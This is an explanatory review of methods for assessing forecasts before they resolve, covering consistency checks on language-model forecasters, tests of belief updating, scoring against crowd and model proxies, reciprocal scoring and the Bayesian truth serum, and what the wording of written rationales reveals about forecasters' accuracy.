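Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions. They built the sets from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions had resolved by late August 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The models answered each question separately. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the questions from forecasting sites.

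The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
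| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional checks did well on both sets, but the negation check gave opposite results on the two. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of many calculated from a small group of forecasters, so it is probably partly due to luck.

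Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be better at everything, including arithmetic with probabilities. In the last row, results on the MMLU exam, which contains no forecasts, tracked forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten checks combined. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, tracked accuracy more closely, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

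Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028, so nobody can grade them all yet. Chandak and colleagues used these questions to test OpenForecaster, the model they had trained on the outcomes of past events. Its violations of the implication check fell by 67% after this training, and those of the paraphrase check by 33%, although the training had not aimed at consistency. Its answers became less consistent on the negation check, which again suggests that negation is a poor guide to accuracy.

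### FutureSearch's reviewing model

In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch reported a stronger link in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. The company argues that leading AI agents rarely break the rules of probability, and that their more interesting inconsistencies are between forecasts that obey those rules. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The second number is lower than the first, so the pair passes the implication check. But together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is an 88% chance that Austria is among its targets, which is absurd.

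FutureSearch had a language model look for such conflicts in each agent's forecasts and revise the numbers. It measured inconsistency as the average number of percentage points by which the model changed each forecast. The forecasts came from nine agents on the company's own backtest. According to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, agents in this backtest do their research in a frozen snapshot of the internet.

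The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, at 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, compared with 22 for Brier scores on 1,430 questions.

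The correlation of 0.85 comes from only nine agents, several of which were versions of the same model. Even if the agents had been independent, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Separating more pairs of agents shows only that a measure is precise. The average length of an agent's answers, for example, might separate all 36 pairs without showing which agent forecasts better. The two measures' agreement on the best and worst agents is stronger evidence.

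A more serious problem is that the measure may not capture consistency at all. Forecasts of 8% and 7% don't break any rule of probability, so the reviewing model has to use knowledge of Russia and Austria to recognise that the pair is absurd, and judgement to decide which number to change. If it is a good forecaster, the size of its revisions may simply show how far each agent's forecasts were from its own. Agents with forecasts close to its own would then look both consistent and accurate. The reviewing model may also have learned some outcomes in training. FutureSearch had it work through the questions in date order so that later questions couldn't influence earlier forecasts, but this doesn't remove what it had already learned.

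FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement, *The shared world model behind every forecast*, describes the same revision step as part of its forecasting product. According to the product's documentation, *World Modeling*, the step is on by default.

### A measure that needs no reviewer

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked answers using only arithmetic, which avoided the doubt about the reviewer. They gave 15 models a stock's recent daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. A computer then found the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from betting against the answers.

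In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two combined. The combined figure is 3.34 points higher than the sum of the first two. Someone who bets a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges, and a third of a dollar against the combination, earns about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit also measures how far the answers are from being consistent, because at least one of them would have to move by 1.1 points or more to make them so.

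Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. The betting measure separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and Brier scores separated 32. So consistency can track accuracy without a reviewer's judgement. Memory may account for some of the correlation, because several of the models had training data from after the test dates, and a model that remembered the outcomes would be both perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate.

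The test covers only stock returns, where a good forecast depends largely on estimating a distribution from past data. Andrews and Sarkar didn't show that the same ranking of models would hold for elections or wars.

They also found that GPT-OSS-120B's consistency depends heavily on how the user asks. Adding the sentence "my gut says the probability is around 70%" increased its inconsistency roughly tenfold. When they asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A model given all the questions together can make its answers add up without having any more information about the stock, so it is better to run these checks with each question in a new conversation.

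### Why repair sometimes helps

Removing inconsistencies from a model's forecasts may not make them more accurate, even if inconsistent answers contain errors. Paleka and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated related questions, collected the model's answers, and replaced them with the prices that the trader in their betting market would have set. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

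FutureSearch's repairs improved all nine agents' Brier scores by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The average gain was 0.0048 on the forecasts that the reviewing model changed. The least consistent agents tended to gain the most.

The two results may not conflict. Gains this small are hard to detect, so the earlier experiment could have missed them. The methods also differ in an important way, which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a candidate's margin of victory. A model gives the candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest change that makes these answers consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was already right and the change makes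 it wrong.

Even in the second case, the repair reduces the two answers' total squared error, from 0.04 to 0.025. The smallest repair always reduces this total, because the true probabilities are consistent. But the entire improvement may be on a question that a researcher invented for the check, while the score counts only the original question. Knowing which answer to change requires evidence about the event.

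Yuan and colleagues, some of whom work at the investment firm Bridgewater, compared several ways of repairing forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100% but were off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large misses extra weight). This doesn't fit FutureSearch's claim that leading agents rarely break logical rules. For the main repair, the researchers trained a smaller model on past outcomes to read GPT-5.1's answers and reasoning on a group of related questions and produce new probabilities.

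| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the answers consistent | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% |
| Trained reviewer | −9.3% |
| Trained reviewer without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained reviewer with no training for consistency | −9.7% |
| Trained reviewer with ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |
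| Average of ten answers to the same question, no reviewer | −6.6% |

Almost all of the trained reviewer's improvement remained when the researchers stopped training it for consistency, and when they replaced the related questions with repeated answers to a single question. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed GPT-5.1's reasoning. The reviewer seems to have improved accuracy mainly by weighing evidence well, with little contribution from consistency. GPT-5.1's own repair followed all the rules but made the forecasts worse.

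These results make it more likely, but don't prove, that FutureSearch's measure partly reflects the skill of its reviewing model. Yuan and colleagues had a language model generate variations on each question, which add little new information, while FutureSearch's reviewing model compared different real questions, which may provide more. FutureSearch could test this by having the same model review each forecast without seeing the others. If the model's revisions still predicted accuracy just as well, the link between revisions and accuracy would not depend on consistency.

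### Revisions over time

Forecasts of the same event on different dates should also be consistent. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance today, and its past forecasts suggest that it will give 70% next week. If the information available today gives good reason to expect that rise, today's forecast should already be 70%. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities it might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Individual revisions can be large, but the information the forecaster already has should not predict a rise or fall on average.

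In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derive a test from this property. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is therefore probably overreacting to news.

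The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast moves from p to r, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r).

For a rational forecaster the average of r is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose candidate A must carry two states to win, each state is an independent coin flip, and the first reports before the second. The forecast starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The forecast rises to 50% if A carries the first state and drops to 0% if not.

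| Results | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| A carries both | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| A carries only the first | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| A carries only the second | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| A carries neither | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four cases are equally likely, and the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the initial uncertainty, none of which remains at the end.

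In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. On the sports betting exchange Betfair, price movement came close to matching the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid fluctuations.

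A forecaster can fail the test on a single question if the forecast moves enough. For a forecast that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Thirty swings between 50% and 80% would exceed this limit. The test can't detect predictable revisions from 50%, because the expression above is always zero when p is 50%. A forecaster who starts every question at 50% and always moves to 75% would pass, although anyone could predict the revisions.

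Random variation in a language model's replies can look like overreaction. If each reply varies around the model's usual answer with a standard deviation of five points, every revision adds about 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement. Over thirty daily forecasts, that adds about 0.15, while total movement for a question that starts at 50% should average only 0.25. A tester can reduce this noise by averaging several replies each day. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the movement test to AI agents, along with a simpler test of whether a model's current belief predicts its next revision.

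*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) presents the simpler test. The score is the slope of the best-fitting line when each change in a model's belief is plotted against its initial belief. A rational forecaster's slope would be zero. A positive slope means that the higher a model's initial probability, the more it tends to revise upwards, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

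They tested six models on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. With a slope of 0.037, a belief that starts at 80% rises by about two points more per step than one that starts at 20%. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no slope differed significantly from zero.

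On forecasting questions, setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. He et al. did not find this link for the conference decisions, which they suggest may be too noisy to show it.

The scores depend on another language model, GPT-4o, which estimated the belief expressed at each point in the reasoning. Random errors in its estimates of the starting belief would make the slope more negative, so they can't explain the positive results. But the slope can also be positive because a model starts with an overly cautious estimate, near 50%, and then improves it by reasoning.

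He and colleagues studied changes during a single chain of reasoning, without new outside evidence, so their results don't show how a model revises a forecast over months of news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) addresses that question by comparing models' revisions with those of human forecasters, and reports fundamental difficulties in modelling how beliefs change.

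### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also satisfies implication, and/or, and two of the variants, for a total of seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may help explain why the conditional checks tracked accuracy best, since a model can't pass them by staying close to 50%. A forecaster who never revises the 50% before the outcome also looks perfectly steady.

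Confident forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A more realistic case is a contestant who answers every question as if one result of the 2024 election were certain, which keeps the answers consistent with one another.

FutureSearch argues that good agents rarely produce forecasts that are consistent but wrong, because each forecast would have to be reasonable by itself while all of them erred in the same direction. But a single mistaken assumption can cause this. A model that expects AI progress to stall, for example, could give sensible and compatible forecasts about chip sales, electricity demand and employment that all turn out too low. Such shared assumptions matter more over ten years than over one month. FutureSearch calls consistency the best signal available for forecasts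 too distant to grade, but its evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, so the link between consistency and accuracy remains untested at longer horizons.

Consistency also becomes less informative once developers aim for it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better. When GPT-5.1 repaired its own forecasts, every violation disappeared, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

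## Using other forecasters in place of the outcome

A tester must wait years to check a forecast about 2036 against the outcome, but can score it now against other forecasts of the same event, if any exist. A quantity that stands in for the unknown outcome is called a proxy. ForecastBench uses the crowd's forecast as a proxy when it scores forecasts on market questions that are still open.

### When a proxy gives the right ranking

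As shown earlier, if two forecasters give an event the probabilities a and b, their Brier scores differ by a² − b² − 2(a − b)y, where y is the outcome (1 or 0). This difference is linear in y, so a tester can replace y with a proxy whose average equals the true probability without changing the expected difference or the expected ranking.

A good proxy can also be less noisy than the outcome. If the true chance is 70%, the outcome is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. A crowd forecast centered on 70% might have a standard deviation of about 0.10. With that proxy, the researcher in the earlier example would need about 32 questions, instead of about 660, to distinguish a forecaster who always said 60% from one who correctly said 70%.

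These advantages depend on the proxy being right on average. The table shows what happens if the true chance is 70% but the crowd says 60%.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the crowd | Expected Brier score against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the worse forecaster gets the better proxy score. The forecast closer to the crowd's scores better, so the ranking reverses once the crowd's forecast drops below 65%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the forecasters had said 30% and 70%, the ranking would have reversed only once the crowd dropped below 50%. A slightly biased crowd can therefore still be used to identify bad forecasters, but not to rank good ones reliably. If the crowd is wrong in the same way on every question, adding questions only makes the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

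### Proper proxy scoring

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove that the Brier score remains proper when a proxy replaces the outcome if and only if the proxy's average equals the true probability. Their own proxy is the average of everyone's forecasts, moved away from 50%. An average of m becomes m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), so 70% becomes 84%.

They justify this step with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, see heads, and correctly give the next toss a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%. But if the two people had watched the same toss, 68% would be right. How far to move the average therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

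Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on a year of data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they used proxy scores on up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster, then checked that choice against Brier scores based on the actual outcomes of 30 other questions.

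That check is unreliable, because the same forecaster won on two sets of 30 resolved questions only 71% of the time. After allowing for this, Witkowski and colleagues estimate that 30 real outcomes identify the better forecaster 82% of the time, compared with 73% for 30 proxy scores and 50% for guessing. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes. The algebra predicts this for a proxy with little noise and some bias.

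### Surrogate scoring

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022), Liu, Wang and Chen score forecasts against a biased proxy for the outcome and correct for the proxy's errors. To score one forecaster, they pick another at random and use that person's probability to draw a "yes" or "no", so a forecast of 70% becomes "yes" 70% of the time. This answer is often wrong, but a tester who knows how often it is wrong can apply the same kind of correction as for wrongly recorded outcomes.

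The method estimates the error rates without using any outcomes:

1. Over many similar questions, the tester draws answers from three different forecasters. Suppose one forecaster's answer is "yes" on 38% of questions, two forecasters both have "yes" on 22%, and all three have it on 15.9%.
2. If the answers were unrelated, two forecasters would both have "yes" on only 14% of questions (0.38 × 0.38). The extra agreement shows that something is influencing both of them.
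3. The method assumes that this common influence is the truth. The three percentages then give three equations with three unknowns: the base rate, the error rate when the event happens, and the error rate when it doesn't. Here the solution is a base rate of 30% and an error rate of 20% in both cases.
4. A base rate of 70% with error rates of 80% would produce the same percentages, so the tester has to know whether most of the events happen.

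The correction removes the bias but adds noise. In this example, the variance is about three times what it would be with real outcomes, so the tester needs about three times as many questions.

The assumption in step 3 holds only if the forecasters' errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that the method also works for a question with no objective answer, such as whether an essay is well written, if a single hidden factor explains why the judges agree. But if forecasters agree because they all make the same mistake, the method treats that mistake as the truth.

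Liu and colleagues tested their scores on 14 sets of human answers. The correlation with real Brier scores was above 0.8 in nine of them. Of the people whom surrogate scoring placed in the top 10%, 40% were also in the top 10% by Brier score. Seven of the sets came from forecasting tournaments in which the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions. Agreeing with a crowd that accurate is almost the same as being right, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the scores work on questions that crowds do badly on. When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and simple proxy scoring had a correlation above 0.8 in more sets than surrogate scoring did.

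*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical use of surrogate scoring, in which people forecast whether published scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. Many of the studies will never be repeated, and the paper says it can't confirm whether the method found the best forecasters.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict the answer of a skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents the method partly as a way to handle questions that no future event can settle, such as how many lives a policy would save compared with doing nothing. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If people expect the other team to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do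 the same.

Forecasters can also match one another without doing careful research. In an example from a paper by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all copy a number from a quick search. The paper shows that these strategies stop working if everyone knows that at least one of the three always researches the question carefully, and if they expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

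The method also gives forecasters a reason to leave out information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A forecaster who believes the other team is biased also has a reason to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, but this evidence comes from questions that could be resolved.

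In June 2021 the researchers tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with a different way to win a cash prize. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations relative to the average of the lottery group.

| Basis for the prize | Median error (lower is better) |
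|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |

The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the full range of values each person considered likely, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast carefully, but not that the people closest to the panel were the most accurate. In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of proven forecasters estimate how policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams reached similar conclusions, which the researchers consider sound even with hindsight. The teams' agreement is weak evidence by itself, though, because the method rewards people for agreeing.

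### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can favour a minority answer. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than people predicted score higher. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

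Suppose we ask 100 people whether a bridge will open on time. Thirty-five have heard about a fault in the steel and say no. The other 65 haven't, and they say yes and predict that only 10% will say no. The 35 realize the fault isn't widely known, so they predict 20%. The average predictions in the table don't add up to 100% because the method uses geometric means.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer |
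|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 86.4% | ln(0.65 / 0.864) = −0.28 |
| No | 35% | 12.7% | ln(0.35 / 0.127) = 1.01 |

"No" scores higher, although most people said yes, because it was nearly three times as common as predicted. According to MIT, a later method that Prelec helped develop also compares actual with predicted popularity, and takes the "surprisingly popular" answer as correct. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* presents that method as a remedy for crowds in which an ignorant majority outvotes the experts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that it has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong.

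The scores in the bridge example would be the same if the fault were a false rumour that 35 people believed. The method finds beliefs that are more common than people predicted, which are often but not always the beliefs of people who know more.

### Agreement with the crowd as a sign of skill

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, tested whether forecasters' closeness to the crowd can be used to identify skill before any question resolves. One of their measures is a forecaster's expected Brier score if the crowd's probabilities were true. In an example from their 2021 slides, someone gives himself a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, and a crowd gives him 25%. His Brier score would be 0.72 if he finished and 0.02 if he didn't. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives about 0.20. This equals his squared distance from the crowd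 (0.01) plus a term that is the same for every forecaster (0.19), by the same algebra used to prove that the Brier score is proper.

Atanasov and Himmelstein's main analysis covered 175 people who forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health five times, about three weeks apart. People's crowd-based scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their real Brier scores on the same events, but this partly reflects how accurate the crowd happened to be on those events. A better test of skill is whether crowd-based scores on some events predict Brier scores on others. The researchers tried all 462 ways of dividing the events into groups of five and six, and the average correlation was about 0.44.

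According to the slides, this was almost as good as using real Brier scores from the first group of events. Five or six outcomes are a noisy measure of skill, so the crowd-based scores only had to match a low standard. The 462 divisions also reuse the same 11 events, several of which depended on the 2020 US election or the pandemic. For comparison, Atanasov and Himmelstein list studies in which forecasters' Brier scores on one set of questions correlated at 0.36 to 0.75 with their scores on another.

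*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a larger study of 894 people, also supports the method. It reports that crowd-based scores measured forecasting ability more efficiently than outcome-based scores. Its simulations show when a crowd's forecast is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome is.

Crowd-based scores seem better at identifying poor forecasters than exceptional ones. In the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, the person with the best crowd-based score in the earlier rounds later forecast about as well as the average of a much larger random group. Selecting people this way helped mainly by excluding those who made large errors, and it did not produce forecasts more accurate than the crowd's.

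### When the crowd is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that they can give a forecaster a poor score for being right when the crowd is wrong. If forecasts are scored by how close they are to the crowd's, a forecaster who copies the crowd exactly always gets the best possible score. The superforecasters on ForecastBench were more accurate than the market price, but scoring by closeness to that price would have ranked them below someone who copied it.

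This objection is less serious when nobody can see the crowd's forecast and its errors are random. If the crowd is too high as often as it is too low, and its errors are unrelated to those of the forecasters being scored, the errors worsen everyone's average score by the same amount. The most accurate forecaster still gets the best expected score over many questions, despite losing on some.

Forecasters' errors are less likely to be random when a whole field shares an assumption. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts all expected slower AI progress than occurred. A proxy score based on their forecasts would have favoured people who shared this error over people who correctly predicted faster progress. A tester can check for this bias on similar questions that have already resolved, but there may be few or none for forecasts ten years ahead.

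Budescu and Chen's contribution score measures how much a crowd's accuracy changes when one person's forecasts are removed. It rewards useful information that nobody else has, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. So far, no score based only on closeness to other forecasts can distinguish valuable disagreement from error on a single question.

### Errors that language models share

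Using several language models as the crowd would be cheap, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Suppose a tester uses the average forecast of several models as the proxy, and this average is typically 15 percentage points from the true probability. The table compares two new models. The first model's errors are as large as the proxy's and have a correlation of 0.9 with them. The second model is more accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the proxy's.

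| New model | Typical error | Average squared error | Average squared distance from the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the others | 15 points | 0.0225 | 0.0045 |
| Different from the others | 10 points | 0.0100 | 0.0325 |

The proxy score strongly favours the less accurate model.

Adding more models doesn't help much if their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, 20 models reduce random error only as much as 1.6 independent ones would. Moving their average away from 50%, as Witkowski and colleagues did with human forecasts, could also make it overconfident, because models that rely on the same articles add little new evidence to each other's forecasts. If every model gives the same yes-or-no answer to each question, surrogate scoring fails completely, because its equations imply an error rate of zero even if many of the answers are wrong.

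A tester can look for shared errors on resolved questions, but when an unlikely event happens, all good forecasters miss it, so their misses are correlated even if they judged independently. It is more informative to check whether the models' misses resemble one another more than they resemble those of equally accurate human forecasters on the same questions.

Human forecasts may therefore be a better proxy for scoring a language model than forecasts from similar models, provided the model can't copy them. GPT-4.5, for example, largely copied the market prices in its prompt. Even when the human forecasts are hidden, they aren't fully independent of the model's, because people and models often read the same news.

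## What people's written explanations reveal about their accuracy

A proxy score requires other forecasts of the same event, but a reader often has only one forecast and the explanation that came with it, which forecasters call a rationale. The rationale should help the reader judge the forecast, because it shows some of the facts and reasoning behind the probability. However, the features that make a rationale convincing often differ from those associated with accuracy. The clearest example is detail, which can make a prediction more persuasive but less likely to come true.

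### Why detail misleads

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. A suspension with an invasion can't be more probable than a suspension from any cause, but the second group gave higher estimates. The table shows the geometric means of the estimates for this result and two similar ones.

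| Who estimated | Outcome in 1983 | Estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The two powers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |

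Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than to judge how likely the two are to occur together. Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 2% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 25% chance of leading to a suspension of diplomatic relations. The chance of both is then 0.5%, but someone thinking of the 25% will tend to guess too high.

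Each person in the experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who had overlooked Poland might reasonably have raised their estimate of a suspension after being reminded of it. But the two averages can't both be right, and adding one clause more than tripled the estimate, even though the clause contained no evidence.

The effect is stronger in a long story, where each plausible step makes the story more appealing but less likely to be entirely right. The earlier story made ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, so the chance that all ten were right was only 11%. With five such claims, it would be 33%.

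Detail is still useful in a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the narrower range is more likely to be wrong. Readers make a mistake when they treat the detail as a reason to believe the forecast.

Estimating the parts separately helps. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group of men is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Only 31% did so when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and only 11% when they also had to give numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages.

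### Wording and skill

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) carried out the first systematic study of whether people's language reveals their forecasting skill. They compared the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate forecasters in a sample from the website Good Judgment Open. The accurate group wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks, compared with 47 for the inaccurate group. The accurate forecasters also used more numbers and less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often, and wrote more about the past and less about the future.

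A computer could distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones about 70% of the time from the text of their explanations alone, compared with 50% for guessing. When Zong and colleagues used a computer to rank people by only the first explanation each had written, 64 to 67 of the top 100 belonged to the more accurate half of forecasters. When they ranked people by the Brier score of their first forecast, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known, 62 of the top 100 did.

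Expressions of uncertainty were harder to interpret. On the website, the better forecasters expressed uncertainty more often. Zong and colleagues then compared the most and least accurate earnings forecasts of each of 19 financial analysts, and found that the analysts expressed uncertainty less often in their accurate forecasts. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. A reader who has only one hedged explanation from a stranger therefore can't tell whether the hedging is a sign of accuracy or inaccuracy.

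Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for kinds of reasoning as well as kinds of words. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took the first step towards a base rate by comparing the case with similar past events, writing that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

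Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to detect such comparisons and applied it to explanations from a four-year forecasting tournament. People whose explanations contained more comparisons tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.32, the highest of any feature tested, followed by 0.28 for weighing conflicting considerations. In the final year, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's results.

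### Turning sixty patterns into one score

In June 2026, some of the same researchers published a much broader test, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They used 55,463 forecasts with explanations from the Good Judgment Project's 2011 to 2015 tournament. They included only the first explanation each person wrote for a yes-or-no question in a season, and left out any shorter than ten words. Half of the explanations had 35 words or fewer. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum post, suggests that one reason for such brevity is that few people can spend ten hours on a question when a tournament has thirty or more.

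The scoring worked as follows:

1. The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning in plain language. For each one they predicted whether it would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.
2. GPT-4o read the question, the forecaster's probability and the explanation. It marked each pattern 0 if it was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if the pattern was clear. The researchers then dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations.
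3. A statistical method called LASSO gave each remaining pattern a weight, so that the weighted sum predicted accuracy as well as possible. It set the weight to zero for patterns that added little.
4. To score the explanations for one fifth of the questions, the researchers used weights fitted on the other four fifths. The outcome of a question therefore never influenced the scores of its own explanations.

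Each forecast's accuracy was the crowd's Brier score minus its own, so a positive number means the forecast was more accurate than the crowd. The crowd's forecast was the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts. The table shows six of the 19 patterns that received a weight.

| Pattern | Weight |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the stated probability | +0.023 |
| It calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 |
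| It oversimplifies | −0.005 |
| It speculates about what "could" or "might" happen | −0.007 |
| It cites only evidence for the favoured outcome | −0.010 |
| It expresses extreme confidence | −0.019 |

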